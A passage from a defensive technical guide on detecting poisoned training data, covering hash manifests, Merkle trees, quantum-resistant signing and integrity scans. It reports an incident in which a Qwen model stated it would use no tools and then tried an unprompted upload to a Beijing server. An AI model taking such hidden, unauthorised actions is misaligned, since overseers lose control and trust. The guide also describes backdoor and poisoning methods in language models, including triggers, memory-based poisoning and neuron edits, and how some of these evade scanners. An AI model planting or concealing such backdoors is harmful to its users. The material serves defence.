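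The study illustrates the limit well, but there are other reasons to treat it as weak evidence of how many labels an attacker needs to change. The heaviest version of the attack supposedly mislabelled 192 training trucks, but the training data contained only about 182. The share of trucks the model classified as cars was also nearly the same whether the attack relabelled 48, 96 or 192 training trucks, though one would expect more relabelling to do more harm. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of this model even before the attack, because a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points below the clean model.

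### What operators see after release

Once a model is in use, the evidence of tampering is complaints, odd log entries and statistics that look different from last month's. If a city used the poisoned vehicle model, its traffic counts would show far fewer trucks from the day the model went live. The staff might suspect roadworks or a broken microphone, but they would have little reason to suspect a label file that someone edited months earlier.

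They might also blame data drift, in which a working model's inputs come to differ from the data it learned from. For example, trucks might get quieter as more of them become electric. The NSA and its partners say that drift is the more likely cause if performance changes slowly, and an attack is more likely if it changes abruptly and dramatically, because attackers often want a quick and large effect.

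The abruptness of a change in a model's behaviour is a poor guide to whether its training data was poisoned. Poisoned data takes effect when a newly trained model replaces the old one, so the change is often abrupt, but accidental errors in the new training data take effect at the same time and just as abruptly. Drift can be abrupt too. The agencies' list of its causes includes a data source that switches from miles to kilometres.

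Attacks can also take effect slowly. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Agentic Poisoning*, studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and consult them later. They fine-tuned a model to hide small markers in otherwise normal answers. The markers collected in the agent's notes and triggered harmful responses when the agent later retrieved them, so the attacker did not need to send it anything after release. The share of harmful responses was below 5% before the agent had built up its memory and around 90% afterward.

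In that study, the attacker was the company supplying the model, but someone who could rewrite another developer's fine-tuning data might be able to teach a model the same habit. The agent's memory would be empty at the start of a pre-release test, so the test would reveal little. Operators who later saw the agent get steadily worse would suspect drift if they followed the agencies' rule.

A backdoor with a secret trigger may leave the statistics unchanged. If three people used the trigger in a month, their requests would not show up among millions of normal ones.

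A more useful test is to save some of the inputs that caused trouble and run them through the previous model. If the inputs have drifted, the previous model should have trouble with them too. If it handles them properly, the cause is probably in the new model or its training data. The table shows what the operators could expect in six cases, assuming that the previous model learned from intact data.

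| Cause | When behaviour changes | Previous model on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles slowly become quieter | Gradually | Also fails |
| A data source changes its units | Suddenly | Also fails |
| An annotator mislabels trucks by mistake | On release of the new model | Works |
| An attacker relabels trucks | On release of the new model | Works |
| A backdoor with a secret trigger | Whenever someone uses the trigger | Works, if anyone has saved the input |
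| A backdoor that the agent's own notes set off | Gradually | Works |

The test can't distinguish an attacker's relabelling from an annotator's mistake, because both produce the same wrong labels and so the same model. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out when the stored files changed and who changed them.

A recent dispute shows how little one can learn from a model's behaviour alone. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere asked Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools, but then tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket in Beijing. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the connection. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as warning that Qwen models may try to contact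 servers in China without prompting.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. At a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought a training quirk was more likely.

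The security company Check Point then took the recorded upload command, cut it off just before the destination, and had the model complete it 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. If someone had trained it to send files to one server, we would expect the same address much more often. But the replays began after the model had started the upload, so they can't show why it started the upload or how often it would. Wes concludes that the evidence establishes an unsafe action but not a backdoor.

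Nobody has reported that anyone altered Qwen's training data. If Alibaba kept fingerprints of the data from before training, it could check whether the stored files had changed since then, which further experiments on the model can't show.

### What tests can find before release

Some alterations show up before release if the developer looks at more than average accuracy. The easiest improvement is to report accuracy for each class separately. If the test data contained 39 trucks, a fall from 30 correct answers to 2 would be obvious, but with only five trucks, a fall from four to two might be chance. The developer also needs a test file that the attacker couldn't edit and a record of how many trucks it should contain, because if someone had relabelled all 39 as cars, the report would have no row for trucks.

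Scores for each class can't reveal a backdoor that has no effect until its trigger appears. *Poisoned Acoustics* rates these scores as able to catch relabelling but not backdoors, yet they would have shown the damage in the paper's own backdoor experiment, which stamped a small white square on the pictures of truck sounds. The poisoned model called 94.87% of trucks cars with or without the square, because the relabelling that came with it had already ruined the model's recognition of trucks.

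Language models don't have a fixed list of classes. A developer can report scores by subject, language or type of task, but an attacker can pick a target that has no score of its own, such as one company's file paths.

A developer can check for backdoors by examining the inside of the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that does this. AI News reports that the scanner works without being given the trigger or the behaviour the attacker intended. It was designed for organisations that download other people's models, but developers have the same access to their own.

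The Hacker News (2026) lists three signs that Microsoft found in poisoned models:

- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- The model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples and can leak them, including the trigger.
- Partial or approximate versions of the trigger can also set off the backdoor.

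The leaked examples are probably the most useful of these because they give the tester likely triggers to try in place of hopeless guessing.

Not every attack shows all the signs. The gibberish backdoor makes a model's output more random, which is the opposite of what the scanner looks for. When Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly ignored them. Hu and colleagues used a family of ordinary file paths as the trigger and described them in documents that varied widely in subject and style, so a model might have less fixed text to leak. The relabelled trucks involve no trigger, so a trigger scanner has nothing to find. Finding a working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the data was intact.

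Newer work uses AI agents to inspect models. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a finished agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units in the network, and reports that frontier agents could identify such edits. This is useful for checking a downloaded model, but it may not reveal poisoned data. A model learns the poison during ordinary training, which adjusts all its parameters together, so there may be no separate edit to find.

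The remaining option is to look for poison in the data itself. Developers already filter out junk, and the NSA and its partners recommend adding programs that detect unusual examples. They also concede that filtering cannot yet be guaranteed to remove all malicious material from web-scale data.

Poisoned documents may not look unusual. The most effective ones in the study by Hu and colleagues stated the rule in plain prose. One, a programmer's note about a routine repair, mentioned in passing that a certain path now called for the command. Documents that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent would be easier to filter out, but they worked on only 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for the plain prose.

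A filter would also have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attack works with 250 gibberish documents but fails with 100, removing 60% of the 250 would stop it. But an attacker with write access can just as easily insert 2,500, and the filter would then have to remove 96% of them. False alarms are as much of a problem. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 in the running example, and someone would have to find the 250 poisoned ones among them.

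Finally, filters usually run during cleaning, before the packing program makes the shards. The attacker altered shard 480 after that, so even a perfect filter would have missed the poison unless the developer ran it again on the finished shards. Comparing each shard's hash with one recorded at packing would identify shard 480, whatever the attacker had written in it.

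## Recording a trusted baseline with hashes and signatures

A comparison can reveal the change to shard 480 only if somebody recorded the shard's hash before 10 March. The hashes that a developer keeps for such comparisons are the baseline, and recording one takes seven steps:

1. Inspect the data when it arrives.
2. Fix its exact byte form.
3. Choose the hash unit, the piece of data that gets a hash of its own.
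4. Compute the manifest, a list of all the hash units with their hashes.
5. Summarise the manifest in a single hash, the root.
6. Sign the root.
7. Store the root where nobody who can write to the data can change it.

### Inspecting the data and fixing its bytes

A baseline records the data as it was at the time, including any poisoned data. The NSA and its partners therefore tell organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, to keep suspicious data out of storage, and to sign the dataset when they accept it.

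Inspecting a large dataset can take days, and someone could alter a file after the inspector has looked at it. To catch this, the developer can hash each file as it arrives and sign only the files whose hashes still match after the inspection. Packing files into shards carries a similar risk. If the packing program writes a shard and another program hashes it an hour later, the baseline will include any changes an attacker made during that hour. The packing program should therefore hash the bytes while they are still in memory.

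The same content can be stored as many different byte sequences, each with a completely different hash. Two programs may save the same table with different line endings, or write the same number as 0.5 and 0.50. Unicode, the standard for representing text, has two ways to encode "é". Compressing a file twice with gzip can also produce different bytes, because the format can include a timestamp.

It is safer to hash the exact bytes that the training program will read than to hash a converted copy of the data. The developer can settle on a final form and write the files once before hashing them. Converting the data to a standard form only for hashing removes harmless differences, but every program that checks the data then has to convert it in exactly the same way. The conversion can also hide an attack. For example, if it strips spaces from the ends of lines, an attacker can use those spaces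 as a trigger without changing the hash.

The agencies recommend a similar rule for later edits. When someone permanently crops or resizes a stored picture, the result should go into the database as a new entry with a note of the change. The original entry keeps its hash, so any mismatch between the two is worth investigating.

### Choosing the hash unit

*Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), Google's guidance on AI supply chains, notes that developers have to decide how much detail to record about training data, from dataset names down to individual data points. They also have to decide how much data each hash covers. The table compares three hash units for the running example, using SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes.

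| Hash unit | Number of hashes | Size of all hashes | What a mismatch shows | Data to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1 | 32 bytes | Something in the terabyte has changed | 1 terabyte |
| Shard | 1,000 | 32 kilobytes | Shard 480 has changed | 1 gigabyte |
| Document | 155 million | 5 gigabytes | Which 250 documents have changed | 1.7 megabytes |

In all three cases, the developer has to read and hash the whole terabyte, which takes about 17 minutes at an assumed one gigabyte a second. SHA-256 processes its input in order, so several machines can't share the work of computing a single hash for the whole dataset, and the developer has to recompute it from the start after every permitted change. With a hash for each shard, 20 machines could finish in under a minute, and repacking one shard would change only that shard's hash.

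Hashes for single documents take up about 0.5% as much space as the documents, which is worthwhile because they identify which 250 of the shard's 155,000 documents to examine. For the vendor's fine-tuning data, there is little reason to hash units larger than a record, since the hashes of 20,000 questions and answers would occupy only 640 kilobytes.

A developer who hashes every document should also hash every shard file, because the file may contain headers, indexes or padding that aren't part of any document. An attacker could alter these without changing any document's hash.

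The manifest must also list every file that the training program could read. If the program opens every file in a folder and an attacker adds a 1,001st shard, a check that only confirms the 1,000 listed shards will miss it. The check has to report unlisted and missing files as well as altered ones.

### Labels, identifiers and split files

Hashes of the recordings alone would all have matched after the label attack on the vehicle classifier. *Poisoned Acoustics* therefore proposes one hash per record that covers everything the model learns from:

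hash = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of the spectrogram)

The symbol ‖ means that the program joins the items end to end. Hashing the label and the recording together ties each label to its recording. If the manifest listed separate hashes for labels and recordings, with nothing to connect them, an attacker could swap the labels of a truck and a car, and every hash in the manifest would still match an item in the data.

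The items also need fixed lengths or unambiguous separators. Without them, record 12 with label 3 and record 1 with label 23 both begin with "123", so an attacker could turn one into the other without changing the hash.

The formula doesn't include whether a record belongs to the training or the test data, so an attacker could edit the split file to move most of the trucks out of the training data without changing any record's hash. The developer can include the name of the split in each record's hash, or hash the split file as its own unit. Other small files need hashing too, such as the list of shards to read and the settings that determine how often training repeats each source.

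### Building a Merkle tree

The simplest way to summarise a manifest is to hash the manifest file. For 1,000 shards this is enough, because anyone checking one shard can easily download the other 999 hashes. For 155 million documents, they would have to download 5 gigabytes of hashes to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this download. Each record's hash is a leaf of the tree, each pair of neighbouring hashes is hashed together, and the pairing repeats until one hash, the root, remains.

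A reader can build a small tree by hand using a toy hash. Each label has a score, which is the sum of each letter's position in the alphabet times its place in the label, so "car" scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 18 × 3 = 59. A record's hash is the remainder when its label's score plus ten times the record's number is divided by 97. A pair's hash is the remainder when ten times the left hash plus the right hash is divided by 97. The last column shows the hashes after an attacker relabels record 3 from "truck" to "car".

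| Item | Calculation before the change | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1, car | 10 + 59 = 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Record 2, tram | 20 + 111 = 131 | 34 | 34 |
| Record 3, truck | 30 + 186 = 216 | 22 | **89** |
| Record 4, bus | 40 + 101 = 141 | 44 | 44 |
| Records 1 and 2 | 10 × 69 + 34 = 724 | 45 | 45 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 10 × 22 + 44 = 264 | 70 | **61** |
| Root | 10 × 45 + 70 = 520 | 35 | **26** |

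Changing record 3 changes only the hashes on the path from that record to the root. Someone who has kept the original tree can find the change by comparing the two trees from the root down. The roots differ, the hash for records 1 and 2 matches, the hash for records 3 and 4 differs, and below that only the hash for record 3 differs.

The tree also allows a short proof that a record belongs to the dataset. To prove that record 3 is "truck", the developer supplies the record, the hash of record 4 (44) and the joint hash of records 1 and 2 (45). The checker computes 22, then 70, then 35, and compares the result with the trusted root without seeing any other record. A forger could easily find a false record that produces the same root with the toy hash, but nobody can feasibly do so with SHA-256.

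With 155 million documents, the tree needs 28 levels of pairing, because 27 levels can cover only 134 million. The proof for one document contains one hash per level, so it takes 28 × 32 = 896 bytes. The leaf hashes take about 5 gigabytes, and the hashes above them take about the same. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, points out that giving each node four children instead of two saves about a third of the total storage. The developer would then store about 6.6 gigabytes instead of 9.9, but each proof would grow to 1,344 bytes, because it needs three hashes at each of 14 levels.

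In the running example, the developer can build one tree per shard, with 18 levels for its 155,000 documents, and then a tree of 10 levels over the 1,000 shards. The total is still 28 levels, but the developer can compare the shard roots first and check documents only in shards whose roots don't match. When someone repacks a shard, the developer rebuilds only that shard's tree and the 10 hashes above it.

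Two details of construction affect security. The input to a joint hash is two hashes joined together, or 64 bytes. If the program hashes records the same way, an attacker can present those 64 bytes as a record, and the proof will succeed. Programs prevent this by putting a different prefix on each kind of input, such as "leaf:" or "node:". The other detail is how the program handles a leftover hash when a level has an odd number of them. Some programs pair it with itself, so a list of three records has the same root as a list in which the third appears twice, unless each record's hash includes the record's number. Storing the number of records alongside the root is a wise precaution.

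Berghoff writes that hashes from the intermediate levels of a tree reveal nothing about the data, but the hash of a leaf can reveal its record if the record is short. A proof for record 3 includes the hash of record 4, and if record 4 consists only of a number and one of six vehicle types, anyone can hash all six possibilities and see which one matches. A developer who gives proofs to outsiders should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

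### Hashing tables by column and row

If a table has one hash per row, a mismatch shows which row changed but not which cell. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, published in November 2026, Ali and Cassioli hash each cell separately, together with its column name and row number. The value 42 in row 3 of the column "amount" is hashed as the text "col:amount:3:42". The cell hashes in each column form a tree, and another tree joins the roots of the columns. The program also rejects any row that has more fields than the header, because the extra fields would belong to no tree.

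The researchers tested the method on synthetic tables of 50 rows. In each of eight trials per table size, they altered one random cell, and the program identified it every time. They point out that this was bound to happen because every cell has its own hash. An ordinary Merkle tree with one leaf per row identified only the right row, so a person would have had to check up to 30 cells to find the altered one.

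The extra precision makes the tree slower to build. With three columns it took 21.8 milliseconds, 4.1 times as long as the ordinary tree. With 30 columns it took 194.8 milliseconds, or 29.7 times as long. The tables tested were all small. The largest, with 800 rows and ten columns, took about a second. At that speed, a table with 155 million rows and ten columns would take more than two days. The program was written for web browsers and hashes each cell with a separate call, so a program designed for large files would probably be much faster.

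Some edits make the method overcount altered rows. When Ali and Cassioli inserted one row into a table of 20, the program reported between 12 and 16 altered rows, depending on the column, because every later row had a different number. If each record had a permanent identifier, comparing two manifests by identifier would show one new record and no other change.

A larger limitation is that the system stores only the root. The root is enough to detect that the table has changed, but not to find the altered cell. For that, the program needs an authentic copy of the table, and it accepts a copy only if it produces the stored root. Someone with both copies can also find the cell using an ordinary file-comparison program, which handles inserted rows better. Hashing by column and row saves work only if the owner keeps the lower hashes too. Ali and Cassioli suggest publishing one hash per column,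 which would identify the altered column without an authentic copy, but not the row. They also concede that a signed flat list of such hashes would locate a single change equally well.

For most training data, a signed manifest with one hash per record is therefore the better choice. It identifies altered records without a clean copy, although the developer needs one to see what those records used to contain. Hashing each cell makes sense for a small table with many columns, where the developer wants to know at once whether someone changed a label or only a comment. It would give no extra detail for the documents in shard 480, because each is a single piece of text.

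### Signing the root

Berghoff requires a digital signature on the root and a reliable way to confirm whose signature it is. If the public key is stored in the same bucket as the data, an attacker can replace the data, the root, the signature and the key together, and the signature check will still pass. Anyone checking the signature should get the public key from somewhere else.

The signer should sign more than the root, because an attacker can replace a file with an older version whose signature is still valid. For example, if version 2 of the label file corrects 500 wrong labels, an attacker can bring those errors back by restoring version 1 with its old root and signature. The signed statement should therefore include the dataset's name, version number, date, number of records and hashing method. The developer should also keep a protected record of which version is current.

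The secret key should not be on the packing machine, where malicious code in a software package could copy it. A hardware signing device prevents copying, but malicious code on a connected computer may still be able to request signatures. Because new dataset versions are infrequent, the developer can require a person to approve each one.

The developer also has to choose a signature algorithm. The NSA and its partners recommend quantum-resistant ones, which should withstand future quantum computers. *Poisoned Acoustics* argues for using them on training data because a dataset's signatures may be needed to verify a model's origins for a decade or more. An attacker who could break the algorithm in 2035 could forge a manifest that appears to date from 2026.

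Replacing older signature algorithms became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement about weaknesses in current cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and their critical systems sooner. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that the federal government-wide deadline has moved from 2035 to 2030. Private developers have no such deadline, but a manifest signed today with an older algorithm will probably need a new signature within a few years.

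The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a NIST standard that *Poisoned Acoustics* also uses. Its security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic recently published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The algorithm is unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement, and it doesn't break ML-DSA. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it has an advantage only when a number called the degree is extremely large, whereas the degree in ML-DSA is 256.

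A group of cryptographers reached the same conclusion in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimate that attacking even the weakest version of ML-DSA with the new algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is infeasible. But they expect others to improve the algorithm soon. They advise organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can, combine algorithms that depend on different mathematics, and make each algorithm easy to replace.

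This advice is hard to follow for a website that makes thousands of signatures a second, but easy for a dataset developer, who needs only one per version. The developer can sign with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, whose signatures are under 5 kilobytes, and sign the same statement again with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which the baseline already relies on, so the second signature adds no new mathematical assumption.

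The hashes themselves probably don't need to change. *Poisoned Acoustics* notes that SHA-256 would remain adequately secure against known quantum attacks. One form of SLH-DSA, which the weaknesses described in the joint statement don't affect, also uses SHA-256.

Making algorithms replaceable also creates a risk. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a flaw in some programs that check JWTs, a common kind of login token. The programs read the signature algorithm from the token itself and accepted "none", so anyone could forge a token. A program that checks a dataset should take its list of permitted algorithms from its own settings, never from the file it is checking.

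### Where to keep the root

The root is only 64 characters long, so the developer can keep it almost anywhere, including on paper in a safe. But programs need to read it regularly, so an online location is more practical. The full manifest can stay in ordinary storage, because anyone can check it against the root. The developer should keep a second copy of the manifest in case an attacker deletes the first.

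The simplest place to keep the baseline is a separate cloud account with its own administrators. Many storage services can also lock a file against changes for a fixed period. The developer has to trust the account's administrators and the cloud provider. The two storage administrators in the inventory can write to the data, so neither should have access to the baseline account. No one should be able to reset passwords for both the data account and the baseline account, since that person could take over both, as the intruder at LiteLLM did with two engineers' tokens. Someone with permission to add baselines could also present altered data as a new version, so each addition should need a second person's approval.

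Outsiders, such as a vendor's customers, still have to trust that the vendor hasn't quietly replaced a root kept in a separate account. A signed append-only log gives them better evidence, because the operator can't remove or change old entries without leaving traces. The log is itself a Merkle tree, and the operator signs its root at intervals. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can check that the current log still contains all the earlier entries. The operator could still show different logs to different users, but users can test for this by comparing the roots they have received.

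Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software, runs a public log of this kind. Its model-signing tool lets a signer log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account instead of managing a long-term key, according to the tool's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The developer then has to trust that company too, and anyone who takes over the account can create signatures in the developer's name. A false signature would appear in the log, but it would pass as real unless someone noticed it there. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for entries they didn't make.

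*Poisoned Acoustics* suggests that git, the system programmers use to record versions of code, could also act as the log. But the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, and only people who had kept older copies could prove it.

The third possibility is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Ali and Cassioli chose one because it has no single operator users must trust, and they accepted transaction fees in return. Users must still trust that the blockchain runs its programs correctly, that nobody can rewrite its records, and that the owner's secret key is safe. Because anyone can register any root, users also need a reliable way to learn which address belongs to the owner, such as the owner's website. The researchers used only a test network and played both owner and recipient themselves. Another concern since December is that Ethereum, the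 best-known blockchain for such programs, has relied on ECDSA signatures for ordinary accounts, which are not quantum-resistant.

For a developer protecting its own data, recording the baseline in a separate account and in a log should be enough. The log guards against a dishonest administrator of the account, and the account remains available if the log goes offline. This fits the agencies' advice to record changes so that no single party can alter the data undetected. A blockchain is worth using mainly when several organisations exchange data and can't agree on who should run a log.

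### Dataset formats, hubs and signing tools

Chuvakin writes that tools for storing datasets and tracking their versions are less mature than those for code, but several formats and hubs support hashes. Croissant, a widely used format for describing datasets, has a field for the SHA-256 hash of each file. This hash helps detect tampering by someone who can edit the data file but not the description.

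Hugging Face keeps each dataset in a git repository, so a developer can download a specific version by its identifier instead of taking the latest. An attacker with a stolen token could upload a new version, but the developer's program would still request the old one. Git's identifiers have traditionally used SHA-1, and researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the developer should also compute SHA-256 hashes after the first download.

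Content Credentials are signed records of where a media file came from and how people have edited it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use them for datasets. A single credential can hold the hash of a dataset stored as one file. For a dataset with many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an ingredient, and pictures in the dataset can have their own credentials.

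The most developed signing format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a bundle with its hash and has one signature over the whole list. The bundle can include datasets as well as a model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC hub and Google's Kaggle have adopted the format for models. Its use for datasets is newer. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented it as an extension of model signing that could help developers find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

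A developer could use OpenSSF's format for the 1,000 shards today, but would need another program for the 155 million documents. Version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool, from October 2025, can hash whole files or pieces of files but not single records. By default it also ignores files that belong to git, so an attacker could alter those without causing a mismatch.

The tool's instructions for signing with a key also cover only elliptic-curve algorithms such as ECDSA, which don't meet the agencies' 2025 recommendation. In January 2026, Trail of Bits reported that Sigstore users could now choose among several algorithms. ML-DSA was not yet one of them, though Trail of Bits engineers had written code to prepare for it. A developer who can't wait for ML-DSA support can create the manifest with the OpenSSF tool and sign that file again with OpenSSL, a standard cryptography program that has supported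 ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 3.5.

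## Checking stored data continuously

To detect tampering with a signed baseline, the developer has to compare the stored data with it. To keep the poisoned text in shard 480 out of the model, the developer must do this within the lead time, which is 41 days in the running example but could be only a few hours.

### Tripwire and file integrity monitoring

Administrators began checking ordinary computers this way in the early 1990s. Kim and Spafford first released Tripwire in November 1992, after a series of break-ins in which administrators had trouble finding all the backdoors intruders had left (*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, 1993). The program recorded a hash of each system file in a database. It then hashed the files again regularly, typically every day, and reported any that had changed, appeared or disappeared. This practice is now known as file integrity monitoring.

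Some earlier tools compared only details such as a file's size, owner and modification time, but an intruder with full control of the machine could edit the disk directly and leave all of these unchanged. Others used CRCs. On a workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford needed 0.42 seconds to find a change to a login program that preserved its 16-bit CRC, and they estimated that a 32-bit CRC would take four hours. When they tried to match a cryptographic hash, they found no match after several weeks of searching on 130 workstations.

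An intruder who can edit the database or the checking program can hide any change. Kim and Spafford therefore told administrators to keep both on read-only media, and built Tripwire so that it didn't depend on other programs on the machine. For training data, the developer can run the scans from a separate account with read-only access to the data, and fetch the signed root from the protected location described in the previous section.

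Most files on a working computer are supposed to change, and a long report of harmless changes can hide an important one. Tripwire let administrators choose which changes to ignore for each file. Users said the ability to update its database was among its most important features, because files kept changing for unforeseen reasons. Finished shards are easier to monitor because nothing should change them, but annotators may edit label files every day. Until someone approves a batch of edits and records a new baseline, a scan can't distinguish a malicious edit from an annotator's work.

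In its first year, Tripwire caught several intruders. It also found changes that administrators had made without telling their colleagues, and at least one failing disk. A developer who monitors training data should expect alerts from a similar mix of causes.

### Full scans and the detection window

A full scan hashes every unit in the dataset and compares the results with the manifest. It detects any alteration present when it reads the file, however the attacker made it, but misses one that the attacker reverses before the next scan, for example by restoring a shard after training has read it. Detecting such an alteration requires checking the data as training reads it.

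Suppose the program checks each shard every *T* hours and an attacker alters one at a random moment. The next check of that shard comes *T*/2 hours later on average, and at most *T* hours later. If the program reports mismatches only at the end of a scan, the developer also has to wait for the scan to finish. Reporting each mismatch immediately avoids this delay.

If the lead time is *L* hours, the scan finds the alteration before training reads it only if the next check comes within those *L* hours. The probability is

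P = *L* / *T*, or 1 if *L* is greater than *T*.

| Time between scans | 1 hour's lead | 12 hours' lead | 7 days' lead | 41 days' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 4% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 0.6% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 days | 0.05% | 0.6% | 8% | 46% |

In the running example, a daily scan would have found the change to shard 480 by 11 March, with 40 days to spare. It would probably miss a change made only an hour before training reads the shard.

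The table also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the scans happen. If shard 480 is scanned at 2 a.m. every day, an intruder who has seen the schedule can alter the shard at 3 a.m., before a training run reads it at 4 a.m., and the scan will not find the change in time. If the developer scans at a random time each day instead, the chance of finding the change in time returns to about 4%, whatever hour the attacker chooses. But two scans can then be almost 48 hours apart, and the average wait for the next scan after a change rises from 12 hours to 14.

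### What a full scan costs

The previous section's estimate of 17 minutes for hashing a terabyte assumed one gigabyte a second. If each processor core works at that speed, 100 cores can hash a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) in about 2.8 hours. Recent processors are faster. A contributor to Python's bug tracker timed the hash function SHA-256 and a newer one, BLAKE3, on a single laptop core. The table shows what those speeds would mean for a full scan. AVX2 and AVX-512 are processor features that let a core work on several pieces of data at once.

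| Method | Speed per core | 1 terabyte, 1 core | 1 petabyte, 100 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 1,000 MB/s | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| SHA-256 | 1,816 MB/s | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| BLAKE3 with AVX2 | 4,898 MB/s | 3.4 minutes | 34 minutes |
| BLAKE3 with AVX-512 | 8,754 MB/s | 1.9 minutes | 19 minutes |

Unlike SHA-256, BLAKE3 can work on several parts of the same file at once. But the difference in speed may not matter much in practice. The test used an input of only 64 kilobytes, whereas a real scan has to fetch the data from storage first. One hundred cores running SHA-256 at full speed would need about 180 gigabytes a second, more than many storage systems can deliver. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, likewise found that disk speed, rather than cryptography, limited their integrity checks.

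The price of a scan depends mostly on where the scanning program runs. Amazon's listed price for sending data from its cloud to the internet starts at $0.09 a gigabyte after the first 100 gigabytes each month. A developer who scanned the terabyte once from an office computer would pay about $81, and daily scans would cost about $2,600 a month. A single scan of a petabyte would cost around $50,000 even at the lowest listed rate of $0.05 a gigabyte.

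A program that runs on a rented machine in the same cloud region avoids the transfer charge, but the developer pays for the machine and for each read request. Amazon's standard price in the United States has long been $0.0004 per 1,000 reads. At that price, the requests needed to scan 1,000 shards cost a few cents at most, even if the program reads each shard in 100 pieces. If the developer had stored the 155 million documents as separate files, the requests for each scan would cost $62.

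Almost any developer can scan a terabyte every hour. Scanning a petabyte every hour would take about 150 cores running SHA-256 continuously and would read 280 gigabytes a second from the storage system, which may also have to supply the training run. A developer with that much data might scan it once a day or once a week and use less demanding checks in between.

### Checking a random sample

One cheaper check is to hash a random sample of the data. Suppose the program picks each hash unit with probability *f*, and the attacker has altered *k* units. One altered unit escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

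P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned documents, the program has to sample a fraction *f* = 1 − 0.01^(1/250), or 1.83%, of all documents. That is about 2.8 million documents, or 18 gigabytes of text. If it sampled 1.83% of the shards instead, it would read the same amount of data but have only a 1.83% chance of finding the alteration, because all 250 documents are in shard 480.

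The required sample size depends heavily on how many units were altered. The attack on the vehicle classifier relabelled 48 recordings, and the program would have to check 9.1% of the data to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one record were altered, it would have to check 99% of the data for the same chance. Small datasets can be hashed so quickly that there is no reason to sample them.

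Sampling documents can take longer than a full scan. A hard disk that needs 10 milliseconds to find each document will take almost eight hours to read 2.8 million of them. At 200 megabytes a second, the same disk could read the whole terabyte in order in less than an hour and a half. Solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, are much faster at scattered reads.

A developer who can check only 18 shards a day should work through all of them in turn instead of drawing a new random sample each day. New samples would have a little over a 50% chance of including shard 480 within 41 days, because they would often repeat shards already checked. Checking the shards in a secret fixed order raises the chance to 74% and amounts to a full scan of all 1,000 with a *T* of 56 days. The program should still list all the file names every day, which takes almost no time and reveals added or missing files.

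### Proofs that remote storage still holds a file

Cryptographers have studied sampling for a related problem. A customer stores a large file with another company, keeps no copy, and wants evidence, without downloading the file, that the company still has it. Two groups proposed solutions in 2007.

In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski (2007) begin with a simple method. Before handing over the file, the customer chooses a secret key, computes a hash of the key and the file together, and keeps both the key and the result. Later the customer reveals the key and asks the company to compute the same hash. The company can't have prepared the answer in advance, so it needs the file. But each key works only once, and the company has to read the whole file for every check.

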